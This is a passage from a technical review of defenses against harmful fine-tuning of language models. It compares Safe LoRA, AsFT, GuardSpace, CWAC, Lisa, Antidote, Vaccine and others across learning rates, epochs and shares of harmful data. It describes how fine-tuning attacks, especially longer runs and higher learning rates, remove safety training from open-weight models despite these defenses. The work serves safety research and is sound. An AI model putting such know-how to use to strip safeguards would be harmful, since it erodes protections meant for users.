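Yang and colleagues tested Safe LoRA at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, training for ten epochs on 1,000 examples in batches of eight, or 1,250 steps. They tried projecting different numbers of layers and chose 40, which gave the best balance between safety and accuracy. At this learning rate, how well the defense appeared to work depended on the task and the model. With 10% harmful data, it lowered Llama-2-7B-Chat's harmful score from 17.6 to 5.6 on AGNEWS, but only from 56.0 to 36.0 on GSM8K. On AGNEWS with Llama-3-8B, it lowered the score from 73.6 to 26.4.

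AsFT acts during training. It adds a penalty to the task's loss:

total loss = task loss + λ‖D‖²

where D is the part of the update orthogonal to the alignment direction, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Yang and colleagues used λ = 1. The penalty discourages movement away from the alignment direction but does not forbid it. If training settles at a minimum, the two forces balance:

D = −g / (2λ)

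where g is the part of the task's gradient that lies in the penalized directions. The learning rate doesn't appear in this equation, which is a reason to expect AsFT to tolerate a range of learning rates. But the rate still determines how quickly the model reaches the balance and how much it moves around it.

The case for penalizing these directions rests on a test in which Yang and colleagues moved the weights by hand. Llama-2-7B-Chat stayed safe until its weights had moved by about 13% of their size along the alignment direction, but only 1% along a direction obtained from harmful fine-tuning. The corresponding figures were 66% and 1.5% for Qwen-2-7B, and 31% and 0.5% for Gemma-2-9B. Yang and colleagues describe the safe region as a narrow basin. If moving the weights by 1% in a harmful direction is enough to make a model unsafe, how far fine-tuning moves them matters a great deal.

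It is less clear that AsFT works by separating harmful from harmless movement. The alignment direction is one among millions, and almost any update is nearly orthogonal to it. Yang and colleagues measured the cosine similarity of updates to the alignment direction, where 0 means orthogonal and 1 means the same direction. It averaged 0.0006 for harmful updates and 0.0085 for random ones, and they gave no figure for harmless fine-tuning. The penalty may therefore act largely as a limit on all movement.

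Their results at different penalty strengths fit this interpretation. On GSM8K, raising λ from 0 to 100 reduced the harmful score from 56 to 0.4, but accuracy fell from 26.0% to 15.6%, close to the original model's 13.8%. The trade-off was much better at moderate strengths. With λ at 0.5, the harmful score was 4.5 and accuracy was 24.4%.

In the main comparison, AsFT had a harmful score of 4.0 on AGNEWS and 14.4 on GSM8K, lower than Safe LoRA's on both. Both defenses scored higher when much more of the data was harmful. On AGNEWS with 30% to 60% harmful examples, AsFT's scores ranged from 15.6 to 22.0 and Safe LoRA's from 23.8 to 26.4, while the undefended model scored between 56 and 68.

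AsFT also needs the base model's weights, which some developers do not publish. For those cases, Yang and colleagues offer a variant that estimates a harmful direction from harmful examples and steers training away from it. With 20% harmful data on AGNEWS, the variant scored 26.0, compared with 6.0 for the standard version and 46.8 without a defense.

### Fixing the outputs on harmful prompts

Another approach is to choose updates that have no effect when the model reads a harmful prompt. SaLoRA does this with a fixed module that pushes the effect of the LoRA update away from the features associated with safety. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce SaLoRA in their own set-up for *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, and it did worse than every other defense they compared. They published no scores for it, so the failure could reflect the training settings, the data or their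 implementation. Still, the result suggests that SaLoRA's published performance doesn't transfer easily to a different set-up.

Their own defense, GuardSpace, has two parts. Before training, it splits each weight matrix into components and ranks them by how much they contribute when the model reads harmful prompts. It freezes the components that contribute most and builds the trainable LoRA-style matrices from the 128 that contribute least. Then it adds a projector P to the update, chosen so that

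PX = 0

where the columns of X are the inputs that a layer receives while the model reads a set of harmful prompts. The trained layer computes (W′ + BAP)X, where W′ is the frozen part. Since PX is zero, this equals W′X whatever values training gives to B and A.

This is a stronger guarantee than freezing. If every trained layer has an exact projector, the first trained layer produces the same output as before on the chosen prompts, so the next one receives the same input, and so on through the network. The model then processes those prompts exactly as it did before fine-tuning, at any learning rate and after any number of steps.

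The guarantee is narrower in practice, for three reasons:

- **New prompts.** A harmful prompt outside the chosen set produces an input x for which Px may not be zero. The output then changes by BAPx, which grows as training enlarges BA.
- **Later words.** If X contains only the inputs from reading the prompts, the guarantee covers the first word of the answer. After that the model is also reading its own answer.
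- **Room for an exact projector.** Most of Llama-2-7B's matrices take 4,096 inputs. At eight tokens each, 520 prompts already supply 4,160 input vectors, which could leave no direction for which PX is exactly zero. The projector would then have to allow directions in which X is merely small, and the remaining effect would grow with the size of the update.

Zhang and colleagues built the projector from 520 prompts and tested GuardSpace on harmful prompts that were not among them. On GSM8K with 10% harmful data, GuardSpace reduced Llama-2-7B-Chat's harmful score to 3.6, with an accuracy of 28.0%. The score was 52.0 without the projector, and 5.2 with the projector but ordinary LoRA matrices. The difference between 5.2 and 3.6 is small enough to be classifier error, so the projector accounted for nearly all of the reduction. When they built the projector from only 120 prompts, the score was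 24.8, but it fell to between 4 and 6 once they used more than about 220.

They also measured safety after each of the first eight epochs. With the projector, the model answered almost no harmful prompts throughout, while without it the share of successful attacks rose above 20% after six or seven epochs. A test that ended after five epochs would probably have made the projector look much less important than it was.

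GuardSpace has the best results in that comparison, but the other defenses' scores on Llama-2-7B-Chat are identical to those in the AsFT paper to the second decimal, so both papers rest on one set of baseline results at one learning rate. The gap between GuardSpace's 3.6 and AsFT's 14.4 on GSM8K also depends on which AsFT figure one uses. Yang and colleagues report 3.2 for AsFT at the same λ = 1 in the table where they vary λ.

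Zhang and colleagues varied the share of harmful data, the number of prompts, the number of trainable components and the number of epochs, but not the learning rate. They report a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ for the baselines but do not list one for GuardSpace. Even if the rates were the same, they would affect GuardSpace and LoRA differently, because GuardSpace's trainable matrices start from existing parts of the model, while one of LoRA's starts at zero.

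### Constraining weights and activations together

Peng and colleagues designed CWAC to deal with a weakness of defenses that restrict only the weights. A layer's output depends on its weights W and its input h. If fine-tuning changes both, the output before any nonlinear operation changes by

WΔh + ΔWh + ΔWΔh

Restricting ΔW shrinks the second and third terms but not the first, which comes from changes in the input. Restricting the activations on known harmful prompts still allows weight changes that alter the outputs on new harmful prompts. Peng and colleagues therefore restrict both ΔW and the activations.

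Their analysis drops the third term because it is small when both changes are small. That approximation gets worse at higher learning rates. If the weights and the inputs both change ten times as much, the first two terms grow tenfold and the third grows a hundredfold. Their argument also applies mainly to defenses that leave some layers unrestricted, because a layer's input changes only if the weights in earlier layers change or the model reads different text.

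CWAC restricts the weights with a projector much like GuardSpace's, but only in the last matrix of each feed-forward block in the middle layers. It also restricts the activations with a sparse autoencoder, a separate small network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, few of which are active at once. Peng and colleagues pick the 100 features most closely tied to refusals. During fine-tuning, they feed the model harmful prompts alongside the task data and penalize any change in those features.

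The projector may block less than the theory suggests. The published algorithm multiplies the gradient by the projector before each step, but the experiments use AdamW, which can undo a projection of the gradient. Any weight change that the projector failed to block would grow with the learning rate. In another passage, Peng and colleagues describe projecting the weight update itself, which would avoid the problem.

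At the default settings, CWAC had the lowest average harmful score of the seven methods on all four models. It scored 10.8 on Llama-2-7B, 9.8 on Llama-3-8B, 24.2 on Mistral-7B and 10.1 on Gemma-2-9B. SPPFT did better than CWAC on AGNEWS with Mistral and Gemma.

The evidence that both restrictions are necessary is mixed. Mistral's average harmful score was 19.3 with the projector alone, better than the 23.8 with the full method. For Llama-2-7B on SST-2, the score was 12.1 with the projector alone and 15.8 with the full method, but the main comparison reports 9.9 for the full method on the same model and task. Because results vary this much between tables, a difference of a few points isn't enough to show that one defense is better than another.

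### The settings behind the published results

The results above come from quite different training runs. Those for SPPFT and Safe LoRA use the settings of the later comparisons, not those of the papers that introduced the methods.

| Defense and test | What stays fixed or restricted | Trained weights | Learning rate | Epochs | Examples | Batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing safety weights, Wei and colleagues | Weights with high safety scores | All others | Not stated | Not stated | 10, 50 or 100 | Not stated |
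| SPPFT, Peng and colleagues | Layers linked to refusals | All others | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 | 5,000 | 1 |
| Safe LoRA, Yang and colleagues | Direction of the finished update | LoRA, rank 8 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 10 | 1,000 | 8 |
| AsFT, Yang and colleagues | Movement away from the alignment direction | LoRA, rank 8 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 10 | 1,000 | 8 |
| AsFT with full fine-tuning, Yang and colleagues | Same | All | Not stated | 10 | 500 to 2,500 | 32 |
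| GuardSpace, Zhang and colleagues | Outputs on harmful prompts | LoRA-style, rank 128 | Not stated | Not stated | 1,000 | Not stated |
| CWAC, Peng and colleagues | Outputs of some matrices, and refusal features | All | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 | 5,000 | 1 |

The learning rates in the table are misleading on their own. AsFT's main test used a higher rate than CWAC's but probably changed the weights less. By the Thinking Machines rule of thumb, AsFT's rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ with LoRA corresponds to about 5 × 10⁻⁶ with full fine-tuning, a quarter of CWAC's rate. CWAC's run also took twelve times as many steps, though each step used only one example, so more of the weight change would have been noise that cancels out.

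The undefended baselines show how much this can matter. After training on harmless AGNEWS data, the undefended Llama-2-7B-Chat had a harmful score of 2.4 in Yang and colleagues' experiments, the same as the original model, but 45.3 in Peng and colleagues' experiments. Differences in the test prompts may explain some of that gap, but preserving safety is much harder in the second experiment.

### Why AsFT looks robust in one sweep and fails in another

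Yang and colleagues and Peng and colleagues both ran AsFT at many learning rates, and they reached opposite conclusions.

Yang and colleagues report that AsFT keeps harmful scores low over a wider range of learning rates than SafeInstr, which adds examples of safe behavior to the training data, or BEA, which adds examples that teach the model to associate a hidden trigger with safe answers. They mention rates from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 8 × 10⁻⁴ when describing how accuracy changed, but they show the harmful scores only in a chart and do not say in the text where the safe range ends.

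Peng and colleagues varied the rate from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻³ with five epochs of training. They report how far the harmful scores had risen once the rate reached 10⁻⁴:

| Method | Harmful score before the rise | Harmful score at 10⁻⁴ | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 53 | 80 | 27 |
| AsFT | 47 | 82 | 35 |
| CWAC | 35 | 68 | 33 |

At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, AsFT was no safer than using no defense. Peng and colleagues describe CWAC as much more stable, but its score nearly doubled, rising almost as much as AsFT's. CWAC did better in this sweep because its scores started lower. At the higher rate, the model with CWAC still answered about two-thirds of the harmful prompts unsafely.

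The two sweeps may conflict less than they seem to. Yang and colleagues used LoRA for their main experiments, while Peng and colleagues used full fine-tuning by default. If the tenfold rule holds here, the highest rate Yang and colleagues mention, 8 × 10⁻⁴, corresponds to about 8 × 10⁻⁵ with full fine-tuning, slightly below the rate at which Peng and colleagues found AsFT had failed. A LoRA on two attention matrices also leaves most of the network unchanged, whereas full fine-tuning can change every layer.

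The amount of training probably widened the gap. With 5,000 examples and a batch size of one, five epochs take 25,000 steps, twenty times as many as in Yang and colleagues' standard run. Peng and colleagues do not say whether the sweep kept those default settings.

AsFT's penalty may also have differed in strength, because it depends on how many weights the fine-tuner trains and how far they move. Setting λ = 1 therefore doesn't give the same penalty in full fine-tuning as in LoRA. Peng and colleagues do not state the λ they used for AsFT. If they kept a value suited to LoRA, AsFT may have done worse than it could have with a tuned λ.

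Yang and colleagues tested AsFT with full fine-tuning on AGNEWS with 20% harmful data. It lowered the harmful score from 46.8 without a defense to 9.8, compared with 22.0 for Safe LoRA, and accuracy barely changed. But ten epochs of 1,000 examples in batches of 32 take only about 313 steps, and the default run of Peng and colleagues was 48 times longer. Yang and colleagues also don't give the learning rate for this test, so it can't show whether AsFT withstands full fine-tuning at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴.

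In the learning-rate sweep by Peng and colleagues, CWAC's lowest reported score is 35, which is higher than any of its scores in the main comparison and higher than the 30.8 it had on SST-2 when half the data was harmful. The undefended model's score of 53 is also surprisingly high if it comes from the lowest rates, where the weights would barely move. The sweep probably used a harder set-up, such as more harmful data or a model with weaker refusals, but Peng and colleagues do not report the model, the task or the share of harmful examples. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing the three methods than for predicting how harmful a model would become at a given rate.

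AsFT most likely protects a model during short LoRA runs at ordinary learning rates, but not when full fine-tuning moves the weights much farther. A direct test would run AsFT with both LoRA and full fine-tuning on the same model and data, at enough learning rates to find where AsFT fails under each. Neither paper does this, and neither GuardSpace nor the freezing test by Wei and colleagues has a published learning-rate sweep.

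## Low harmful scores that come from learning little

A defense can get a low harmful score just by slowing training down, but the model then also learns less of the customer's task. A provider could get much the same result without a defense by lowering the learning rate.

In *Antidote* (2024), Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues tested their own defense and four earlier ones at learning rates from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻³ and for 1 to 40 epochs. With each of the earlier defenses, models became more harmful at higher learning rates and in longer runs, which the researchers called the "hyper-parameter sensitivity issue". The first author, Tiansheng Huang, also led the survey of defenses. Huang and colleagues last revised the paper in September 2025, but the figures below come from the 2024 text.

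### How the four earlier defenses work

Vaccine and RepNoise change the safety training that comes before fine-tuning. Vaccine looks for weights w that solve

min over w of [ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w, ε) ]

where L is the model's error on harmful prompts paired with safe answers, and ε is the disturbance that Vaccine adds to its internal activations. The developer fixes the maximum size ρ before anyone fine-tunes the model, and fine-tuning at a higher learning rate can shift the activations by more than that.

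RepNoise adds a loss that pushes the model's activations on harmful text toward random noise. This should leave little useful structure from which later training could rebuild harmful answers.

Lisa and LDIFS act during fine-tuning. Lisa alternates between the provider's safety examples and the customer's data. In each phase it adds a penalty

(μ/2) ‖w − w₀‖²

where w₀ is the set of weights at the end of the previous phase. LDIFS penalizes changes in activations instead of weights. For each example x in the customer's data it adds

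λ ‖φ(x, w) − φ(x, w₀)‖²

where φ stands for the model's activations and w₀ is now the original aligned model. Neither penalty distinguishes between learning mathematics and learning to answer harmful requests, so both could easily slow the two together.

### Two sweeps on GSM8K

Huang and colleagues safety-trained the base version of Llama-2-7B themselves on 5,000 harmful prompts with answers labeled safe. They then fine-tuned it with LoRA on 5,000 examples, 80% of them GSM8K math problems and 20% harmful. The learning-rate sweep used 20 epochs. The appendix gives a "learning rate" of 5 for both stages of training, which appears to be a mistake. If 5 is the batch size, 20 epochs took 20,000 steps.

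Each cell below gives the harmful score, then fine-tuning accuracy in percent.

| Method | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 52.8 / 4.3 | 70.3 / 14.0 | 80.1 / 23.1 | 77.8 / 21.9 | 79.8 / 23.3 |
| Vaccine | 46.5 / 1.8 | 66.0 / 10.9 | 79.4 / 25.5 | 80.6 / 24.2 | 77.5 / 25.8 |
| RepNoise | 52.5 / 4.8 | 70.1 / 12.6 | 79.0 / 24.9 | 80.2 / 23.5 | 75.5 / 24.7 |
| Lisa | 52.3 / 4.0 | 55.0 / 5.7 | 64.4 / 13.6 | 73.2 / 21.9 | 77.3 / 24.7 |
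| LDIFS | 53.2 / 4.0 | 56.1 / 4.8 | 59.0 / 5.4 | 68.5 / 6.1 | 78.5 / 14.1 |
| Antidote | 53.5 / 4.1 | 61.8 / 11.2 | 65.6 / 17.5 | 65.3 / 16.1 | 68.8 / 20.4 |

The learning rates are less extreme than they look because the LoRA scale factor α was only 4. The earliest updates at a learning rate of 10⁻³ were about as large as those at 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ with an α of 32.

At a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, training can hardly have changed the model. Over 20,000 steps, Adam could move each LoRA parameter by at most about 0.002, which would change the model's weights by at most about 1% of their typical size. The scores in that column are therefore probably close to the models' scores before fine-tuning, so even after safety training, the models probably gave unsafe answers to about half of the harmful prompts. These experiments can show how much of the rise from about 50 to about 80 a defense prevents, but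 not whether it would preserve the safety of a model that started out safer.

Vaccine and RepNoise prevented almost none of that rise. Once the learning rate was high enough for the model to learn the task, their harmful scores were within about four points of the undefended baseline's. Lisa and LDIFS had much lower harmful scores at learning rates of 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, but the model also learned far less mathematics with those defenses.

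The sweep over epochs has the same pattern. A figure caption gives the sweep's learning rate as 10⁻⁵, but the 20-epoch results are identical to those at 10⁻⁴ in the first table, so the learning rate was almost certainly 10⁻⁴.

| Method | 1 epoch | 5 epochs | 10 epochs | 40 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 76.5 / 21.0 | 78.9 / 25.8 | 79.9 / 26.5 | 78.7 / 24.6 |
| Lisa | 55.4 / 4.5 | 54.8 / 4.5 | 71.5 / 21.7 | 75.0 / 24.4 |
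| LDIFS | 56.7 / 4.9 | 61.5 / 5.0 | 64.9 / 5.7 | 72.4 / 6.1 |
| Antidote | 61.5 / 13.6 | 66.8 / 17.8 | 66.6 / 19.8 | 63.6 / 13.9 |

After five epochs on GSM8K, Lisa's harmful score was 24 points below the baseline's, but its accuracy was only 4.5%. Between five and ten epochs the model learned the task, and its harmful score rose by almost 17 points. Huang and colleagues also varied the number of examples on SST2, the sentiment task, while training for 20 epochs. Going from 2,000 to 3,000 examples raised Lisa's accuracy from 49.5%, no better than guessing between two labels, to 91.2%, and its harmful score from 54.0 to 64.3. If the batch size was five, Lisa began to learn between 5,000 and 10,000 steps on GSM8K and between 8,000 and 12,000 on SST2. A test that stopped earlier would have made Lisa look like a strong defense on both tasks.

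Huang and colleagues argue that customers need high learning rates and many epochs to learn their tasks. Their data supports raising the learning rate up to 10⁻⁵, above which the undefended model's accuracy stopped improving. The case for many epochs is weaker. Lisa needed the longer run, but the undefended model reached 21.0% accuracy after one epoch and 25.8% after five.

### Comparing defenses at equal task accuracy

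At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, Lisa's harmful score was 15.3 points lower than the undefended baseline's (55.0 against 70.3), but its accuracy was also lower (5.7% against 14.0%). At 10⁻⁴, both reached 21.9% accuracy, and Lisa's advantage in harmful score shrank to 4.6 points (73.2 against 77.8).

The second comparison is fairer. A customer pays for a model that can do the task, and if a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ leaves it scoring 5.7% on that task, the customer or the provider will raise the rate. The first comparison also credits Lisa with a lower harmful score that a lower learning rate can produce without any defense. At 10⁻⁷, the undefended model had a harmful score of 52.8, lower than Lisa's at 10⁻⁶.

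Two methods will rarely reach exactly the same accuracy, so it is usually necessary to interpolate. Take the undefended runs in the sweep and find the two whose accuracies, a₁ and a₂, lie on either side of the defense's accuracy a. If their harmful scores are h₁ and h₂, the estimated baseline score at accuracy a is

h = h₁ + (h₂ − h₁) × (a − a₁) / (a₂ − a₁)

For Lisa at 10⁻⁶, this gives

52.8 + (70.3 − 52.8) × (5.7 − 4.3) / (14.0 − 4.3) = 55.3

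Lisa's own score was 55.0, so its advantage falls from 15.3 points to 0.3. The same calculation for the other runs gives the following, where a negative number means that the defense did worse than the baseline:

| Defense and learning rate | Accuracy | Advantage at the same learning rate | Advantage at the same accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lisa, 10⁻⁶ | 5.7% | 15.3 | 0.3 |
| Lisa, 10⁻⁵ | 13.6% | 15.7 | 5.2 |
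| Lisa, 10⁻⁴ | 21.9% | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| LDIFS, 10⁻⁶ | 4.8% | 14.2 | −2.4 |
| LDIFS, 10⁻⁵ | 5.4% | 21.1 | −4.2 |
| LDIFS, 10⁻⁴ | 6.1% | 9.3 | −12.5 |
| Antidote, 10⁻⁶ | 11.2% | 8.5 | 3.4 |
| Antidote, 10⁻⁵ | 17.5% | 14.5 | 8.5 |
| Antidote, 10⁻⁴ | 16.1% | 12.5 | 7.3 |
| Antidote, 10⁻³ | 20.4% | 11.0 | 8.4 |

The assessment of LDIFS changes the most when accuracy is considered. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, it had the lowest harmful score of any method, 21 points below the baseline, but an undefended model trained at a lower rate could have matched its accuracy with a lower harmful score. LDIFS seems to have limited the learning of mathematics more than it limited harmful answers. Between 1 and 40 epochs of training, its harmful score rose by almost 16 points while its accuracy rose by 1.2.

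These estimates are rough. The baseline has no runs between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶, where its accuracy more than tripled, so a straight line may fit poorly there. Each harmful score comes from 1,000 prompts, so a difference of up to about four points between two runs could be chance. Lisa's remaining advantage is barely larger than that, although the epoch sweep gives similar values of 3 to 5 points.

The method has two other limits. First, it works only at accuracies that both the defended and undefended models reach. Vaccine and RepNoise reached higher accuracies than the undefended model did at any learning rate, so at those accuracies there are no undefended results to interpolate between. Second, on an easy task, many settings can produce the same accuracy with very different harmful scores. On SST2, after training on 5,000 examples, Lisa had a harmful score of 68.2 and an accuracy of 93.2%,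 while the undefended model had a harmful score of 79.4 and an accuracy of 95.2%. But an undefended model trained on 100 examples reached 92.2% accuracy with a harmful score of 65.5. Interpolating between the undefended runs with 100 and 1,000 examples reduces Lisa's advantage from eleven points to about two. The right comparison is therefore with the least harmful undefended run that reaches the required accuracy.

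### A flat harmful score can still be high

To choose which weights to remove after fine-tuning, Antidote gives each weight w a score

score = |w| × average size of the input that w multiplies

where the average is over a set of harmful examples, 2,000 by default. It then sets the highest-scoring weights to zero, 5% of them in the GSM8K experiments. Because this happens after training, Huang and colleagues describe Antidote as agnostic to the learning rate and the number of epochs, and Huang and colleagues kept that claim in the version they published in 2025.

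Antidote's harmful score did stay fairly flat, ranging from 61.8 to 68.8 at learning rates from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³ and from 61.5 to 66.8 over the epoch sweep. But the undefended model's score varied even less over the epoch sweep, from 76.5 to 79.9, because that model already answered most harmful prompts after one epoch. A method can be insensitive to training settings and still be unsafe at all of them. Antidote's score was above 60 at every setting except a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, where the model had learned almost nothing and pruning did not make it safer.

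At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, Antidote removed about half of the increase in harmfulness from the starting point of roughly 53, but task accuracy fell from 21.9% to 16.1%. The paper's text gives the average accuracy loss over the learning-rate sweep as 0.38 points, but the averages in its table differ by about 3.5. Even so, Antidote has the largest advantage of any method in the sweep when methods are compared at equal accuracy.

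Antidote probably doesn't work by finding specifically harmful weights. It gives a high score to any large weight with a large input, whether or not that weight does anything harmful. When Huang and colleagues scored the weights on the customer's harmless examples instead of harmful ones, the average harmful score rose only from 67.4 to 68.5. Scoring the weights by size alone, without any examples, gave 72.1, while the undefended model scored 79.4 on the paper's default task. Much of the benefit may come from damaging the weights that fine-tuning has just adjusted.

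Removing a larger fraction of the weights makes the model safer but less accurate. On SST2, removing 1% gave a harmful score of 73.6 and an accuracy of 95.0%, while removing 25% gave 57.0 and 80.1%. *Panacea* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar trade-off with an even cruder repair, adding random noise to the fine-tuned weights. The noise made the model less harmful, but the largest amount tested cut GSM8K accuracy to 0.7%.

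### Later tests of the same defenses

Wang and colleagues retested Antidote, Vaccine and RepNoise on GSM8K with 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful. Tiansheng Huang is a co-author, so the retest is not fully independent. The retest used LoRA at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ for 20 epochs (2,000 steps). The undefended model had a harmful score of 5.2 after training on harmless data, so it began much safer than the undefended model in the earlier sweeps.

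| Method | Harmful score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 45.8 | 16.2% |
| Vaccine | 25.4 | 13.5% |
| RepNoise | 32.0 | 15.8% |
| Antidote | 27.2 | 15.3% |

Antidote did much better here than in its own paper, with accuracy close to the baseline's. With 20% harmful data, it reduced the harmful score from 67.0 to 35.3. The scores above 60 in the earlier experiments therefore partly reflect a poorly aligned starting model. Still, the model is not safe if it gives unsafe answers to between a quarter and a third of harmful prompts. This comparison also used only one learning rate.

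Vaccine's 20-point advantage is less convincing. When Wang and colleagues tested the models on AdvBench, another set of harmful prompts, Vaccine's harmful score was 49.6 and the undefended model's only 17.7. *Antibody* found almost no benefit on GSM8K even with the usual prompts. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and 20% harmful data, Vaccine scored 23.6 and the undefended model 23.9. Differences in the data may explain the disagreement. *Antibody* reports overlaps between the alignment, fine-tuning and test examples in the collection that much earlier work used, and it uses separate sets instead. Wang and colleagues drew their alignment data from the older collection. A defense applied during safety training could benefit if some of the test prompts also appeared in that training.

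Longer training and different learning rates have also exposed weaknesses in Vaccine and RepNoise, the two defenses that act before fine-tuning. Zloczower and colleagues found that models protected by any of six defenses, including Vaccine, were more harmful after three epochs of attack than at release. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that even small changes in learning rate can make RepNoise collapse.

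Lisa did better in the newer tests than the GSM8K sweeps would suggest. *Antibody* reports that it reduced the harmful score on GSM8K from 23.9 to 5.9, while accuracy fell from 10.9% to 9.2%. On SST2, its harmful score was 22.9, compared with 36.3 for the baseline, and accuracy differed by only 0.2 points. Lisa probably provides some protection beyond slowing learning, perhaps because it keeps training on safety examples. But these runs took only about 1,250 steps, and the comparison has no undefended runs at lower learning rates. Such a run might have reached the same SST2 accuracy with a lower harmful score, as it did in the data from Huang and colleagues.

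The link between learning the task and becoming harmful also appears in *Antibody*'s results for Booster, a defense that trains the model to learn less from a simulated harmful update. When the fine-tuning set grew from 500 to 2,500 examples, always with 20% harmful data, Booster's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 13.3% to 19.9%, and its harmful score rose from 1.6 to 44.5. *Antibody*'s own method remained effective over a wider range of settings than Booster, but its harmful score also began to climb sharply at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴.

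## Continuing the same training for longer

A model with a low harmfulness score partway through a run may still become harmful if the same training continues. Zloczower and colleagues tested six defenses by attacking the defended models for 3,375 steps and measuring each model 21 times along the way. In all 72 runs with a defense, the model was more harmful at the end than at release.

### Six defenses over three epochs

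The six defenses, Vaccine, Booster, VAA, CTRAP, SDD and SAM-unlearning, all act before release. The researchers applied each one to Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B-β, then attacked every resulting model at three peak learning rates. They ran the same attack on the four undefended models. The attack was LoRA training on harmful questions paired with compliant answers, and no harmless data was mixed in.

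At each checkpoint they recorded the model's average StrongREJECT score and its capability, measured as average accuracy on 600 multiple-choice questions from four standard tests. Eleven of the 21 checkpoints fall within the first 70 steps. The first checkpoint is the model as released, because the warm-up starts at a learning rate of zero.

The StrongREJECT score rose by 0.372 on average over the three epochs, with increases ranging from 0.022 to 0.520. In most of the defended runs, it rose during the first epoch, over the same part of training as in the undefended model.

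A rise of 0.022 is a small change to count as failure, so comparing the defended models with the undefended one is more informative. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model finished at 0.528. With 1,000 prompts, even the largest gap, 0.013, could easily be due to chance. Three epochs of training had removed essentially all the protection that any of the defenses gave this model.

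Other runs at the highest learning rate ended quite differently:

| Model and defense | Harmfulness at the end | Capability at release | Capability at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, Vaccine | 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| Zephyr, CTRAP | 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| Qwen3, VAA | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
| Zephyr, VAA | 0.069 or less | 0.425 | 0.378 |

The attack on Llama-2 with Vaccine made the model both more harmful and more capable. CTRAP's model lost some capability but still became very harmful. With VAA on Qwen3, harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and then fell to 0.241 as capability collapsed. Guessing scores about 25% on three of the four tests, so the final model had almost no measurable ability left. Its harmfulness score probably fell because its answers became incoherent, not because it started refusing again.

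VAA on Zephyr is the one clear exception to the general failure. Its harmfulness never exceeded 0.069 at the three learning rates. But before the attack began, its capability was only 0.425, compared with 0.664 for the undefended Zephyr, so the defense had removed more than a third of the model's measured capability. A developer would be unlikely to release such a model, and it may appear safe partly because it can't write a useful answer.

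Zloczower and colleagues conclude that in most cases these defenses delay harmful fine-tuning rather than prevent it, and their results suggest that the delay is often short. Even a longer delay may offer little protection, because thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars (*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, 2026).

Each run in this experiment used a single random seed, so small differences between runs may be due to chance. Every attack used the same dataset, and training for longer meant repeating the same 9,000 examples, so the results don't show what more varied data would do. VAA on Zephyr might also fail in a run longer than the longest one tested.

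The researchers built the defended models themselves. They chose the settings for four of the defenses partly by measuring capability on the same questions they used for their reported results. They adapted SAM-unlearning from a method for removing hazardous biology knowledge. Other versions of these defenses might last longer.

The early checkpoints also make the attack look slower than it could be, because they fall within the warm-up of a schedule meant for the full run. The learning rates of the first 104 steps add up to only as much as those of about 16 steps at the peak rate. An attacker who planned a short run would use a shorter warm-up.

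### Four ways to prepare for a finite attacker

Zloczower and colleagues explain these failures by what the defenses optimize. They sort fifteen defenses into four forms, each of which prepares the model for a limited attacker. The developer minimizes the formulas below, where w is the model's weights and h(w) is its error on harmful answers. A(w) is the ordinary alignment loss, which combines the model's errors on refusals and on harmless tasks.

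Vaccine, VAA and SAM-unlearning prepare for a bounded perturbation. The developer looks for weights at which the model still behaves well after the worst disturbance δ of limited size:

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of A(w + δ) + λC(w)

where C is the error on harmless tasks alone. Vaccine disturbs the activations, and SAM-unlearning disturbs the weights. VAA also disturbs the weights, but its developer first fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data to see which safety examples it forgets, and then gives those examples more influence. In each case the preparation covers disturbances up to size ρ, and an attacker can go further.

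RepNoise prepares the model by removing information:

A(w) − βh(w) + αR(w)

The middle term rewards a high error on harmful answers, and R measures how much usable structure remains in the model's activations on harmful text. The developer can remove only the structure that exists when they apply the defense, and later training can build more. Zloczower and colleagues did not test a defense of this form.

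*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) gives a separate reason for doubt. Two models can contain the same information and still respond differently to training. For example, a model that computes y = wx can be rewritten as y = (u/100)x, with u = 100w. The outputs are identical, but an Adam step that moves u by η changes the effective weight by only η/100. At a fixed learning rate the rewritten model looks far more resistant, but a learning rate a hundred times higher cancels the advantage. The paper reports that changing the parameterization of an unfiltered model reproduces, with little compute, the resistance that earlier work had found after filtering dangerous material from pretraining data.

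Booster, CTRAP and TAR simulate a short attack. If w′ is the model after the simulated attack, the developer minimizes

A(w) + λR(w′)

where R penalizes whatever the developer wants to avoid at w′. Booster takes one harmful step of fixed length ρ and penalizes the drop in harmful error, h(w) − h(w′). For a small step this drop is about ρ‖∇h(w)‖, so Booster mainly shrinks the harmful gradient at the released weights. CTRAP also takes one harmful step, but then trains the resulting model to answer ordinary conversation with a repeated error word. The aim is for harmful fine-tuning to destroy the model's general ability.

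Shrinking the harmful gradient may do little against an attack that uses only harmful data, because Adam rescales gradients. If most of the data is harmless, the harmless gradients set the scale and the harmful ones stay relatively small. This may be one reason Booster does better in tests with 5% to 20% harmful data than when all the data is harmful.

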